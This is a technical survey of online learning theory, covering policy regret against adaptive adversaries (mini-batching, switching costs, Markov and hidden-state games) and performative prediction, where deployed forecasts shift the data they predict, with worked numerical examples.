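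*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a learner sometimes cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. In the paper's example, the learner has two actions, 0 and 1, and earns nothing unless it played 1 in both of the previous two rounds. If it did, it earns 1/2 for playing 1 again and 1 for playing 0. Its best long-run strategy is to play 1 in every round, which earns about $T/2$. But with that history held fixed, playing 0 would have earned 1 in almost every round, so the external regret is also about $T/2$. To keep external regret low, the learner must almost never play 1 three times in a row. It can then earn 1 at most once every three rounds, for a total of about $T/3$, so its policy regret is at least about $T/6$.

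### An adversary that never forgets

No learner can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this using an adversary that reacts only to the learner's first action. Let $y$ be an action that the learner plays in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. The adversary sets all losses to 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise.

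The learner's expected loss is then $p(T-1)$, while any other action, played throughout, would have had zero loss. Policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly in $T$. With two actions, the adversary can choose $y$ so that $p \ge 1/2$. It does not need to know the learner's algorithm, because if it picks $y$ by tossing a coin, it punishes the learner with probability $1/2$ whatever the learner does. External regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss in each round.

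An adversary can also defeat a particular algorithm without permanently punishing a past move. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an adversary that runs a copy of EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. EXP3's probabilities then become equal, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. If the learner had stuck to one action, the adversary's copy of EXP3 would have shifted probability away from that action, and the learner's loss would have fallen towards zero.

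Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore limit the adversary's memory. An adversary is *$m$-memory-bounded* if $f_t$ depends only on the learner's current action and its last $m$ actions, $a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1}$. An oblivious adversary has $m = 0$, and tit-for-tat has $m = 1$. No finite $m$ is enough for the grim-trigger opponent, because a single defection affects all its later moves. The functions $f_t$ may still change arbitrarily from round to round.

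### Mini-batching

If the learner repeats one action for more than $m$ rounds, a memory-bounded adversary forgets everything the learner did before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari use this to turn any bandit algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. Their method, called *mini-batching*, works as follows:

1. Choose a batch length $\tau > m$ and divide the $T$ rounds into $J = \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor$ batches.
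2. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for an action.
3. Play that action for all $\tau$ rounds of the batch.
4. Give the original algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if it were the loss from a single round. Return to step 2.

The original algorithm thus plays a game of only $J$ rounds. Let $R(J)$ be its guarantee on external regret in that game, which must hold against adaptive adversaries, as EXP3's does. For any fixed action $y$, let $\tilde L_j$ be the total loss the learner would have had in batch $j$ by switching to $y$ at the start of that batch. Each loss in the short game is an average over $\tau$ rounds, so multiplying the guarantee by $\tau$ gives

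$$\text{learner's loss} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \tilde L_j \;+\; \tau R(J).$$

The next step is to compare $\tilde L_j$ with the loss of a learner that had played $y$ since round 1. In the first $m$ rounds of the batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the learner's earlier actions. This can add at most 1 to the loss in each of those rounds, or $m$ in total. After that, the adversary remembers only $y$, and the two losses are equal. The sum of the $\tilde L_j$ therefore exceeds the loss of always playing $y$ by at most $Jm$. Fewer than $\tau$ rounds are left over at the end, and they add at most $\tau$. Since $J \le T/\tau$,

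$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau .$$

Longer batches increase the first term because the original algorithm gets fewer observations, but they reduce the second term because the adversary adjusts to a new action less often.

For EXP3 with $N$ actions, $R(J) = \sqrt{7JN\ln N}$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari set $\tau = (7N\ln N)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$, which gives a policy regret of at most

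$$(m+1)\,(7N\ln N)^{1/3}\;T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. More generally, an external regret of order $T^q$ becomes a policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, two actions and $m = 1$, we have $7N\ln N \approx 9.70$, whose cube root is about 2.13. The batch length is therefore $100/2.13$, or about 47 rounds. The three terms of the bound are

$$\tau R(T/\tau) \approx 21{,}356, \qquad Tm/\tau \approx 21{,}277, \qquad \tau = 47,$$

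for a total of about 42,680, or 0.043 per round. Plain EXP3's bound on external regret over the same number of rounds is about 3,115. To bring the bound on policy regret down to 0.01 per round, the learner would need about 78 million rounds.

The learner does not need to know $m$, as long as its batches are longer than $m$. But knowing $m$ helps when $m$ is large. With $m = 10$ and batches of 47 rounds, the bound rises to about 234,000, but lengthening the batches to 345 rounds reduces it to about 87,000. A learner that knows $m$ can also ignore the first $m$ losses in each batch. The original algorithm then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries, because nothing it observes depends on earlier batches.

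The method also works with a more demanding benchmark, an alternative that may change its action up to $s$ times. Each change invalidates the comparison in at most one batch and adds at most $\tau$ to the bound. The original algorithm must then also have a guarantee against such alternatives, so Arora, Dekel and Tewari use a variant of EXP3 that has one.

### The cost of switching

In 2012 nobody knew whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. Arora, Dekel and Tewari had no lower bounds, and thought that EXP3 might do well even without batches. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) largely settled the question by studying one of the simplest adversaries with a memory. This adversary fixes the losses of all actions in advance, but adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever the learner changes its action. An investor who holds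 one share at a time and pays a commission on each trade faces a switching cost like this.

Under bandit feedback, policy regret against this adversary must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. In Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir's construction, the first action's loss follows a random walk, moving up or down each round by a random amount of typical size 1. The second action's loss differs from the first's by $T^{-1/3}$ in every round, always in the same direction, but the learner does not know which action has the lower loss.

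A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which looks the same whether the action is the better or the worse one. It learns about the gap between the actions only by switching, and each switch gives it one comparison blurred by a random step of size about 1. Detecting a gap $\varepsilon$ through such noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which here is $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds the gap is 0.01, so the learner needs about 10,000 switches, which add about 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less, it can't tell the actions apart, so it plays the worse one about half the time and loses about 5,000.

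A random walk does not stay between 0 and 1, though. After a million rounds it is typically about 1,000 steps from where it started, so Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir had to allow losses to drift. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) fixes this by building the walk differently. The loss in round $t$ is a random step away from the loss in an earlier round, found by writing $t$ in binary and changing the last 1 to 0. For example, round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Every round in the first million is then at most 20 steps from the start, and small steps keep the losses between 0 and 1 with high probability.

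Independent losses around a fixed average would stay within bounds even more easily, but they would make the learner's problem too simple. The learner could try one action many times, switch once, try the other many times, and compare the averages. In Dekel, Ding and colleagues' walk, a single switch affects at most 20 comparisons between a round and the earlier round it builds on, so the learner has to switch often.

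Their lower bound is $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$. With two actions and a million rounds, this is only about 6, while mini-batching's upper bound is 42,680, so the result settles the growth rate but leaves a wide range for the regret after any realistic number of rounds. It also gives a trade-off between losses and switches, since an adversary can force any algorithm with regret of order $T^\alpha$, not counting switching costs, to switch about $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times, ignoring logarithmic factors. For unmodified EXP3, $\alpha = 1/2$, so the number of switches, and with it the total switching cost, can grow almost in proportion to $T$.

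### Full feedback

With full feedback, the learner sees both actions' losses every round, so it can compare them without switching. The Follow the Lazy Leader algorithm then keeps both its regret and its expected number of switches to order $\sqrt T$. According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, this was the first proof that bandit feedback makes regret grow faster with $T$ than full feedback does, even with only two actions.

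Full feedback no longer helps if the adversary remembers two past actions. Let $\ell_t$ be the losses from the random-walk construction. The adversary charges each of them one round late:

$$f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \;=\; \ell_{t-1}(a_{t-1}) + \mathbf 1[a_{t-1}\neq a_{t-2}].$$

The loss in round $t$ does not depend on the action in round $t$, so every action has the same loss in that round. A learner that sees the losses of all actions therefore learns no more than one that sees only its own loss, and the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound applies again. Full feedback gives the loss of each current action after the learner's actual past actions, but not the losses after a different past. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible if the learner sees the complete function $f_t$ after each round.

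The resulting growth rates of policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, are:

| Adversary | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers one past action | between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers two or more, up to a fixed limit | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unbounded memory | $T$ | $T$ |

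Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues did not close the gap in the third row. They were surprised by the second and fourth rows, which show that under full feedback, an adversary with a general memory is harder to deal with than a penalty for switching. Mini-batching works by preventing the learner from switching often, which suggests that only rare switching matters.

### When the adversary is another learner

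The adversaries in these lower bounds are designed only to cause regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues consider a repeated game in which the opponent also learns, with the aim of increasing its own payoff. They show that low external regret then implies low policy regret, provided both players use *stable* algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last $m$ moves changes its choice probabilities only slightly, with the total change over $T$ rounds growing more slowly than $T$. For exponential weighting and EXP3, this total is at most $m\sqrt T$. When both players are stable, a few different recent moves by one would hardly have changed the other's behaviour, so the opponent's recorded moves are a good guide to what it would have done.

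This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it counts the opponent's response only to changes in the learner's last $m$ actions, where $m$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$. But an opponent that uses exponential weighting is influenced by the whole history. The following game shows the difference, with the learner's payoff first in each cell:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
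| Learner plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Learner plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever the opponent does, playing up earns the learner 1 more than playing down, so a learner with no external regret learns to play up. The opponent learns to reply with left, and the learner earns 2 per round. If the learner had always played down, the opponent would have learned to play right, and the learner would have earned 3 per round. The learner's policy regret against always playing down is therefore about $T$. Playing down for a few rounds would not have revealed this, because the opponent would have kept playing left and the learner would have earned only 1 per round.

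Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also describe where play ends up when both players have low policy regret in this limited sense. Players with no external regret approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, patterns of joint play in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action if the other continued as before. Players with no policy regret approach a larger set, the *policy equilibria*, in which neither would gain by switching once the other's reaction is taken into account.

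Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but not every policy equilibrium corresponds to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in a policy equilibrium. If one of them switched to defecting for good, the other would follow, and the defector's payoff would fall from 3 to 1. Their play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because defecting would earn 5 if the other player kept cooperating. Lasting cooperation is therefore possible with low policy regret but not with low external regret. Low policy regret does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also a policy equilibrium.

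### Markov games

In a *Markov game*, two players move through a set of states. At each step both choose an action, and the two actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games played in episodes of $H$ steps. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent chooses its own policy in response to the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one. An opponent with $m = 1$ therefore reacts only to the learner's current policy. In one of the paper's examples, a government sets tax rates and citizens may respond by moving elsewhere.

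Policy regret now compares the learner's total reward over $T$ episodes with what the best single policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. If the opponent always plays its best reply, the best policy's total is the most the learner could earn by committing to a policy in advance, as the learner does by committing to down in the game above.

An opponent that never forgets the learner's first policy still forces linear regret. In Markov games, though, limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to make learning practical. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that even an opponent that ignores the learner entirely can make learning extremely slow if it can play a different policy in each episode. Their lower bound on regret is of order $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$, where $A$ is the learner's number of actions, $L$ is the number of policies the opponent uses and $S$ sets the number of states.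 With $S = L = 20$ and two actions, the factor multiplying $T$ inside the square root is about a million.

Learning can be slow even if the opponent's response rule never changes. Suppose the opponent cooperates with exactly one of the learner's policies and responds to all the others in the same unhelpful way. The learner can find the right policy only by trying them one by one, so its regret is of order $T$ until it has tried a large share of them. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about a million.

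Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition they call *consistency*. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. (For $m > 1$, the condition applies to sequences of $m$ policies.) In the example with a million policies and $m = 1$, the learner has to learn only 40 responses, one for each combination of step, state and action. It can then predict the opponent's response to a policy it has never tried.

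They argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally be consistent, but this is doubtful if the opponent plans ahead. Its best move at step 1 may depend on what the learner will do at step 3, so it may respond differently to two policies that agree at step 1. Consistency rules out such an opponent, even if it follows a fixed, entirely predictable rule.

For $m = 1$, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm estimates the game's transitions and the opponent's responses from data. It then plays the policy with the highest value under the most favourable estimates that fit the data, an approach called optimistic planning. Its policy regret grows as $\sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$, where $S$ is now the number of states and $B$ is the number of actions available to the opponent.

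For longer memories, frequent policy changes waste many episodes because the opponent needs $m-1$ episodes to adjust to each one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's second algorithm therefore plays each exploratory policy for a long block of episodes, discards the first $m-1$ episodes of the block, and periodically uses the remaining data to remove poor policies. Its regret also grows as $\sqrt T$, but with a factor of $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any combination of state and action. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but have not proved it.

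### Hidden states

Arora, working alone in 2026, extended these results to games in which the players see only signals about the state. A self-driving car among human drivers faces a problem of this kind, since it cannot observe their intentions and they react to how it drives. The main assumptions are:

- **Fixed rule.** The opponent responds to the learner's last $m$ policies by a rule that does not change over time.
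- **Smooth response.** Small changes in how the learner appears to behave, given what the opponent has seen, cause only small changes in the opponent's response. Like consistency, this excludes opponents that react now to what the learner will do later in the episode.
- **Revealing signals.** Any difference in how the hidden state evolves shows up, with at least a certain strength, in the learner's next few observations.
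- **Correct model class.** The learner has a set of candidate models of the game and the opponent, and one of them is true.

Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that without a smoothness condition of this type, policy regret can be linear even if the opponent has a fixed rule and a limited memory. Arora's algorithm proceeds in epochs. In epoch $e$, it does the following:

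1. Keep every model that fits all the data so far almost as well as the best-fitting one.
2. Among these models and all available policies, find the pair that promises the highest reward.
3. Play that policy for $m-1$ episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent can adjust.
4. Play the same policy for up to $2^e$ more episodes. After each one, check whether the chosen model still fits the data, and end the epoch early if it doesn't.
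5. Add the data from step 4 to the record and start the next epoch.

With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\, d_E\, T} \;+\; mH .$$

The quantity $\bar\beta_T$ grows with the length of the episodes, the size of the model class and the opponent's memory. The *Eluder dimension* $d_E$ is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which, at each step, good predictions for all earlier policies do not ensure a good prediction for the next one.

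Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_E T}$, so the algorithm's dependence on $T$ and $d_E$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In the hard case, the learner chooses among $d$ routes, one of which succeeds slightly more often than the others. The difficulty of finding that route is purely statistical, since the case involves no hidden state or reactive opponent.

This $\sqrt T$ rate does not contradict the earlier $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds, because those bounds assume losses that can change in every round. When the losses follow a random walk, an old observation of one action doesn't help the learner judge another action now, so it has to keep switching to get fresh comparisons. When the game and the opponent's rule are fixed, data from the first epoch are still valid in the last. The learner can compare policies it played thousands of episodes apart, so it needs far fewer switches.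 In a million episodes, at most 21 epochs run to their full length, and the number that end early grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. Smoothness matters because it lets the learner apply what it has learned about one policy to similar ones, so it doesn't have to try them all.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already found that unchanging conditions help in the simpler setting. If each action's losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a learner with bandit feedback can keep its regret very close to order $\sqrt T$ despite switching costs.

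The early-stopping test in step 4 is essential because an optimistic learner favors models that predict high rewards, including false ones that the data have not yet ruled out. The epochs double in length, so the last one can take up about half of all episodes, and without the test the learner might follow a policy based on a false model for all of it. Arora constructs a game that meets all the assumptions, yet where a fixed schedule of epochs has an expected policy regret of at least $T/4$. Even with the test, the guarantee covers only the number of episodes. The search in step 2 is computationally intractable in general, since planning with hidden states is extremely hard even when the learner knows the true model.

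Arora's method also covers some opponents whose memory has no fixed limit. Suppose the opponent responds smoothly to a weighted average of all the learner's policies so far, with the weight of each past policy shrinking by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per episode. The learner then only has to wait longer after each change of policy, for about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million episodes, this is about 146. The adversary in the impossibility proof also has unlimited memory, but the effect of the learner's first move on it never fades.

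## A forecast that changes what it forecasts

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it. In these cases the learner's action is a forecast, and the environment that responds to it is the population whose behaviour it forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called such forecasts *performative* and asked what happens when an institution keeps retraining a model on data that its earlier models influenced.

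### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, such as the weights that a bank gives to income and existing debts. After deploying the model, the learner sees data $z$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$. Usually $z$ consists of a person's features $x$ and an outcome $y$. The function $\mathcal D$ is called the *distribution map*. The learner does not know this map and can observe $\mathcal D(\theta)$ only by deploying $\theta$. In the basic framework, the map is fixed and has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution.

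If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on $z$, its *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this model brings about:

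$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta').$$

A learner that deploys a stable model and then retrains on the resulting data gets the same model back. The two definitions differ in the same way as external regret and policy regret. A stable model has no external regret in expectation, because no other model does better on the recorded data. But it has policy regret if deploying another model would have produced data on which that other model did better.

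### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each person has a feature $x$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and an outcome $y$, which is 0 or 1. The model forecasts that $y = 1$ with probability $\frac12 + \theta x$, while the actual probability is $\frac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)x$. Here $\mu$ is the effect of the feature itself and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast.

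Suppose the learner has deployed $\theta$ and scores another model $\theta'$ on the resulting data. With $m = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, the expected squared loss of $\theta'$ is

$$\left(\tfrac14 - m^2\right) + (m - \theta')^2 .$$

The first term is the randomness of the outcome, which no forecast can remove. The second is the forecast's own error. Retraining removes the second term by setting $\theta' = m$, so each new model is $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$. Repeated retraining settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. To find the optimum, we set $\theta' = \theta$ in the formula, which gives $\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \frac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, with its minimum at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

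With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a learner that starts by forecasting 50% for everyone proceeds as follows:

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for $x=+1$ | Actual probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| Second | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Third | 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| Fourth | 0.131 | 63.1% | 63.3% | 0.2324 |
| Stable point | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
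| Optimum | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model exaggerates, forecasting 70% when the true probability is 65%, which adds 0.0025 to its loss. But the exaggeration also pushes outcomes further from 50% and makes them easier to predict, which lowers the loss by about 0.0047 compared with the stable point. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call reducing loss by fitting forecasts to outcomes *learning*, and reducing it by changing the outcomes *steering*.

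Retraining moves the learner away from the optimum even if it starts there. On the data that $\theta = 0.2$ produces, a model with $\theta = 0.15$ appears to reduce the loss from 0.2300 to 0.2275. Once the learner deploys that model, the population responds less strongly and the loss rises to 0.2313. Further retraining leads back to the stable point.

"Optimal" refers only to the learner's loss. If $y = 1$ means that a borrower defaults, borrowers with $x = +1$ default more often under the optimal model than under the stable one. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies such side effects for binary outcomes that shift linearly with the forecast.

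### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three constants:

- **Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$.** Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity, $\gamma$.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction.
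- **Smoothness, $\beta$.** The slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.

If the learner changes the deployed model by one unit, the data shift by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slope of the loss changes by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Since the loss has curvature at least $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the minimum moves by less than one unit, so retraining brings any two models closer together. Repeated retraining then converges exponentially fast to a single stable point. In the coin example, where only $y$ responds, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is well below it.

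When the sensitivity exceeds the limit, retraining can diverge. Suppose the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$ and the outcome is always $y = 1 + 1.5\,\theta$. The limit is again 1, but the sensitivity is 1.5. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on. If people instead react against the forecast, so that $y = 1 - 1.5\,\theta$, retraining gives 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and so on, with ever wider swings. A stable point exists in both cases, at −2 in the first and 0.4 in the second, but retraining moves away from it.

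The other assumptions matter too. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining may alternate forever between two extreme models, however weak the response is. Retraining can also fail if the response jumps suddenly. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below $\frac12$ and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and is wrong every time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin public schools, where students just below a cutoff in their predicted chance of graduating qualify for extra help and are then much more likely to graduate.

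When the response is weak, the stable point is almost as good as the optimum. It lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the optimum, where $L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

The limit $\gamma/\beta$ can be much stricter than a particular problem requires. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank and 18,357 loan applicants from a real credit data set, in which applicants could adjust three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. The theorem covered only sensitivities below about 0.03. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) reports that retraining still converged at a sensitivity of 25 in a later version of the simulation with three groups of applicants.

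### Stability without assumptions about the response

Above the limit, even finding a stable model can be intractable. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that this problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. But Farina and Perdomo show that the difficulty disappears if the learner can choose at random among several models.

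The learner runs any algorithm with no external regret for $T$ rounds, scoring every model on the data that the deployed one produced. For each future deployment, it then picks at random one of the $T$ models it deployed. No fixed model has an expected loss on the resulting data that is lower than the learner's by more than the regret divided by $T$. This is true for every distribution map, including those with jumps, because the regret guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one the learner influenced.

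In the example with the jump, the forecast approaches 1/2 if the learner retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest. The forecast is then the average of all past outcomes, and the sequence begins 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7. A learner that picks at random between 0.49 and 0.51 has a loss of about 0.260, while the best fixed forecast on the same data has a loss of 0.25.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods tend to prevent runaway feedback loops. But their result concerns external regret, so it does not show that the learner has found a good model. In the coin example, the result holds even if the learner stays at the stable point and never finds the optimum.

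### Search rankings

A deployed system can be close to stable and still have a large influence on its users. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this influence for web search. They recruited 85 people to install Powermeter, a browser extension that could alter the results page before it became visible. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. If someone repeated a search, they saw the same version of the page.

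Between September 2023 and January 2024 the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. They kept 45,625 after excluding each participant's first four days and the pages that the extension could not read reliably. Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a box of shopping offers, the box, the advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

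Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that all the rankings they tried were therefore close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would confirm its ranking even if it had started with a worse one. Google's order did contain some information about relevance, since its first result attracted more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there.

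The researchers chose these changes because of a European antitrust case, in which regulators fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of a rival site's traffic if 80% of the site's visitors came from Google and 70% of those had clicked on a link to it in one of the top two positions. An earlier paper, *Performative Power* (2022), used other researchers' data on search advertising to estimate that the top slot got 21% more clicks than the second.

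The researchers knew the participants or contacted them directly, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users. The results for Bing come from only about 600 searches. The researchers measured only immediate clicks, and their analysis assumed that altering one search does not affect behaviour in the next. They showed that rankings strongly affect the data, but did not test what happens when a search engine repeatedly retrains on those data.

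### Searching for the optimum

Most research on performative prediction aims for stability, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) observes, and only a few papers look for the optimum. The optimum is difficult to find partly because performative risk may have several local minima, even if the loss is strongly convex and the response is weak, and partly because the learner has to deploy models that may perform badly.

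*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) therefore measures the total excess risk incurred during the search. Its *performative regret* is the sum of $\mathrm{PR}(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ over all deployments, which is policy regret for an environment without memory.

A standard bandit algorithm could treat each model as an action and its loss as the only feedback. But the learner sees the data themselves and can score any other model on them. If $\theta$ is the deployed model and $\theta'$ an untried one, the risk of $\theta'$ differs from its score on the data from $\theta$ by at most $L_z\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$. The algorithm uses this to rule out models without trying them:

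1. Choose an error tolerance, and select a set of models such that every remaining candidate is close to one of them.
2. Deploy one of the selected models long enough to estimate the score of every candidate on its data to within the tolerance.
3. Calculate upper and lower bounds on the risk of every candidate. Discard those whose lower bound is clearly above the smallest upper bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the selected models that are still close to a remaining candidate. Then halve the tolerance and return to step 1.

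Suppose the learner in the coin example considers values of $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5 and knows that $L_z\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. If it deploys 0 and then 0.3 and observes the resulting distributions exactly, it can discard every value below 0.036 or above 0.3. A bandit algorithm that used only the two losses would have to allow for the loss changing by up to 2.25 per unit of $\theta$, and could discard only the values below 0.007.

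After $T$ deployments, performative regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt T + (L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}\; T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The *zooming dimension* $d$ describes how quickly the number of nearly optimal models that the learner must distinguish grows as it searches more finely. It is at most the number of parameters. If people do not respond to the forecast at all, $\varepsilon = 0$ and only $\sqrt T$ remains, because the data from one deployment are enough to compare all the models. If they do respond, the search can still be slow. The second term grows as $T^{2/3}$ for $d = 1$ but as $T^{11/12}$ for $d = 10$.

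Jagadeesan and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ for any number of parameters if the data shift linearly with the parameters. The learner then only has to estimate the coefficients of the shift to predict how the data will respond to models very different from any it has tried.

### Fitting a model of the response

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, ask whether a model of the response is still useful if it is wrong. Their learner works in three steps:

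1. Deploy randomly chosen models and record the data that each one produces.
2. Fit a simple model of the distribution map to these records.
3. Calculate which forecasting model would have the lowest risk if the fitted map were correct, and deploy it.

Step 3 requires no further data. The risk of the chosen model exceeds the minimum by at most twice the sum of two errors. The *statistical error* comes from having only $n$ observations and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The *misspecification error*, which more data do not reduce, is the largest gap between any model's true risk and its risk under the best-fitting map.

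One of Lin and Zrnic's examples is a coin that lands heads with probability $\frac12 + \mu\theta + \eta\theta^2$ when the forecast probability is $\theta$. The learner wrongly assumes a straight line, $\frac12 + b\theta$. If it tries forecasts evenly between 0 and 1, its estimate of $b$ approaches $\mu + 0.75\eta$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, this is 0.25, and the different methods lead to these forecasts:

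| Method | Forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 0.649 | 0.228 |
| Optimising against the wrong model | 0.75 | 0.219 |
| True optimum | 1 | 0.200 |

The wrong model therefore still gives a better result than retraining, which ignores the response. The model's misspecification error is 0.05, so the general bound on its excess risk is 0.10, while its actual excess risk is 0.019.

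A method that assumes nothing about the form of the response avoids this permanent error but may need far more data. For a model with ten parameters, Lin and Zrnic cite a bandit bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Halving the statistical error of a fitted model takes about four times as much. In their simulations, the fitted model quickly reached the optimum if it had the right form, and otherwise settled slightly above the minimum risk. Retraining quickly settled at a worse point, and a search that used only the observed losses improved slowly.

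The advantage depends on the model being roughly right. If a fraction $p$ of the population behaves arbitrarily and the model describes everyone else correctly, the part of the bound that more data doesn't reduce is $4p$ for losses between 0 and 1. With $p = 5\%$ this is 0.2, and with $p = 25\%$ it is 1, the maximum loss, so the bound is uninformative. Lin and Zrnic also assess only the final forecast, not the losses from the random deployments in step 1.

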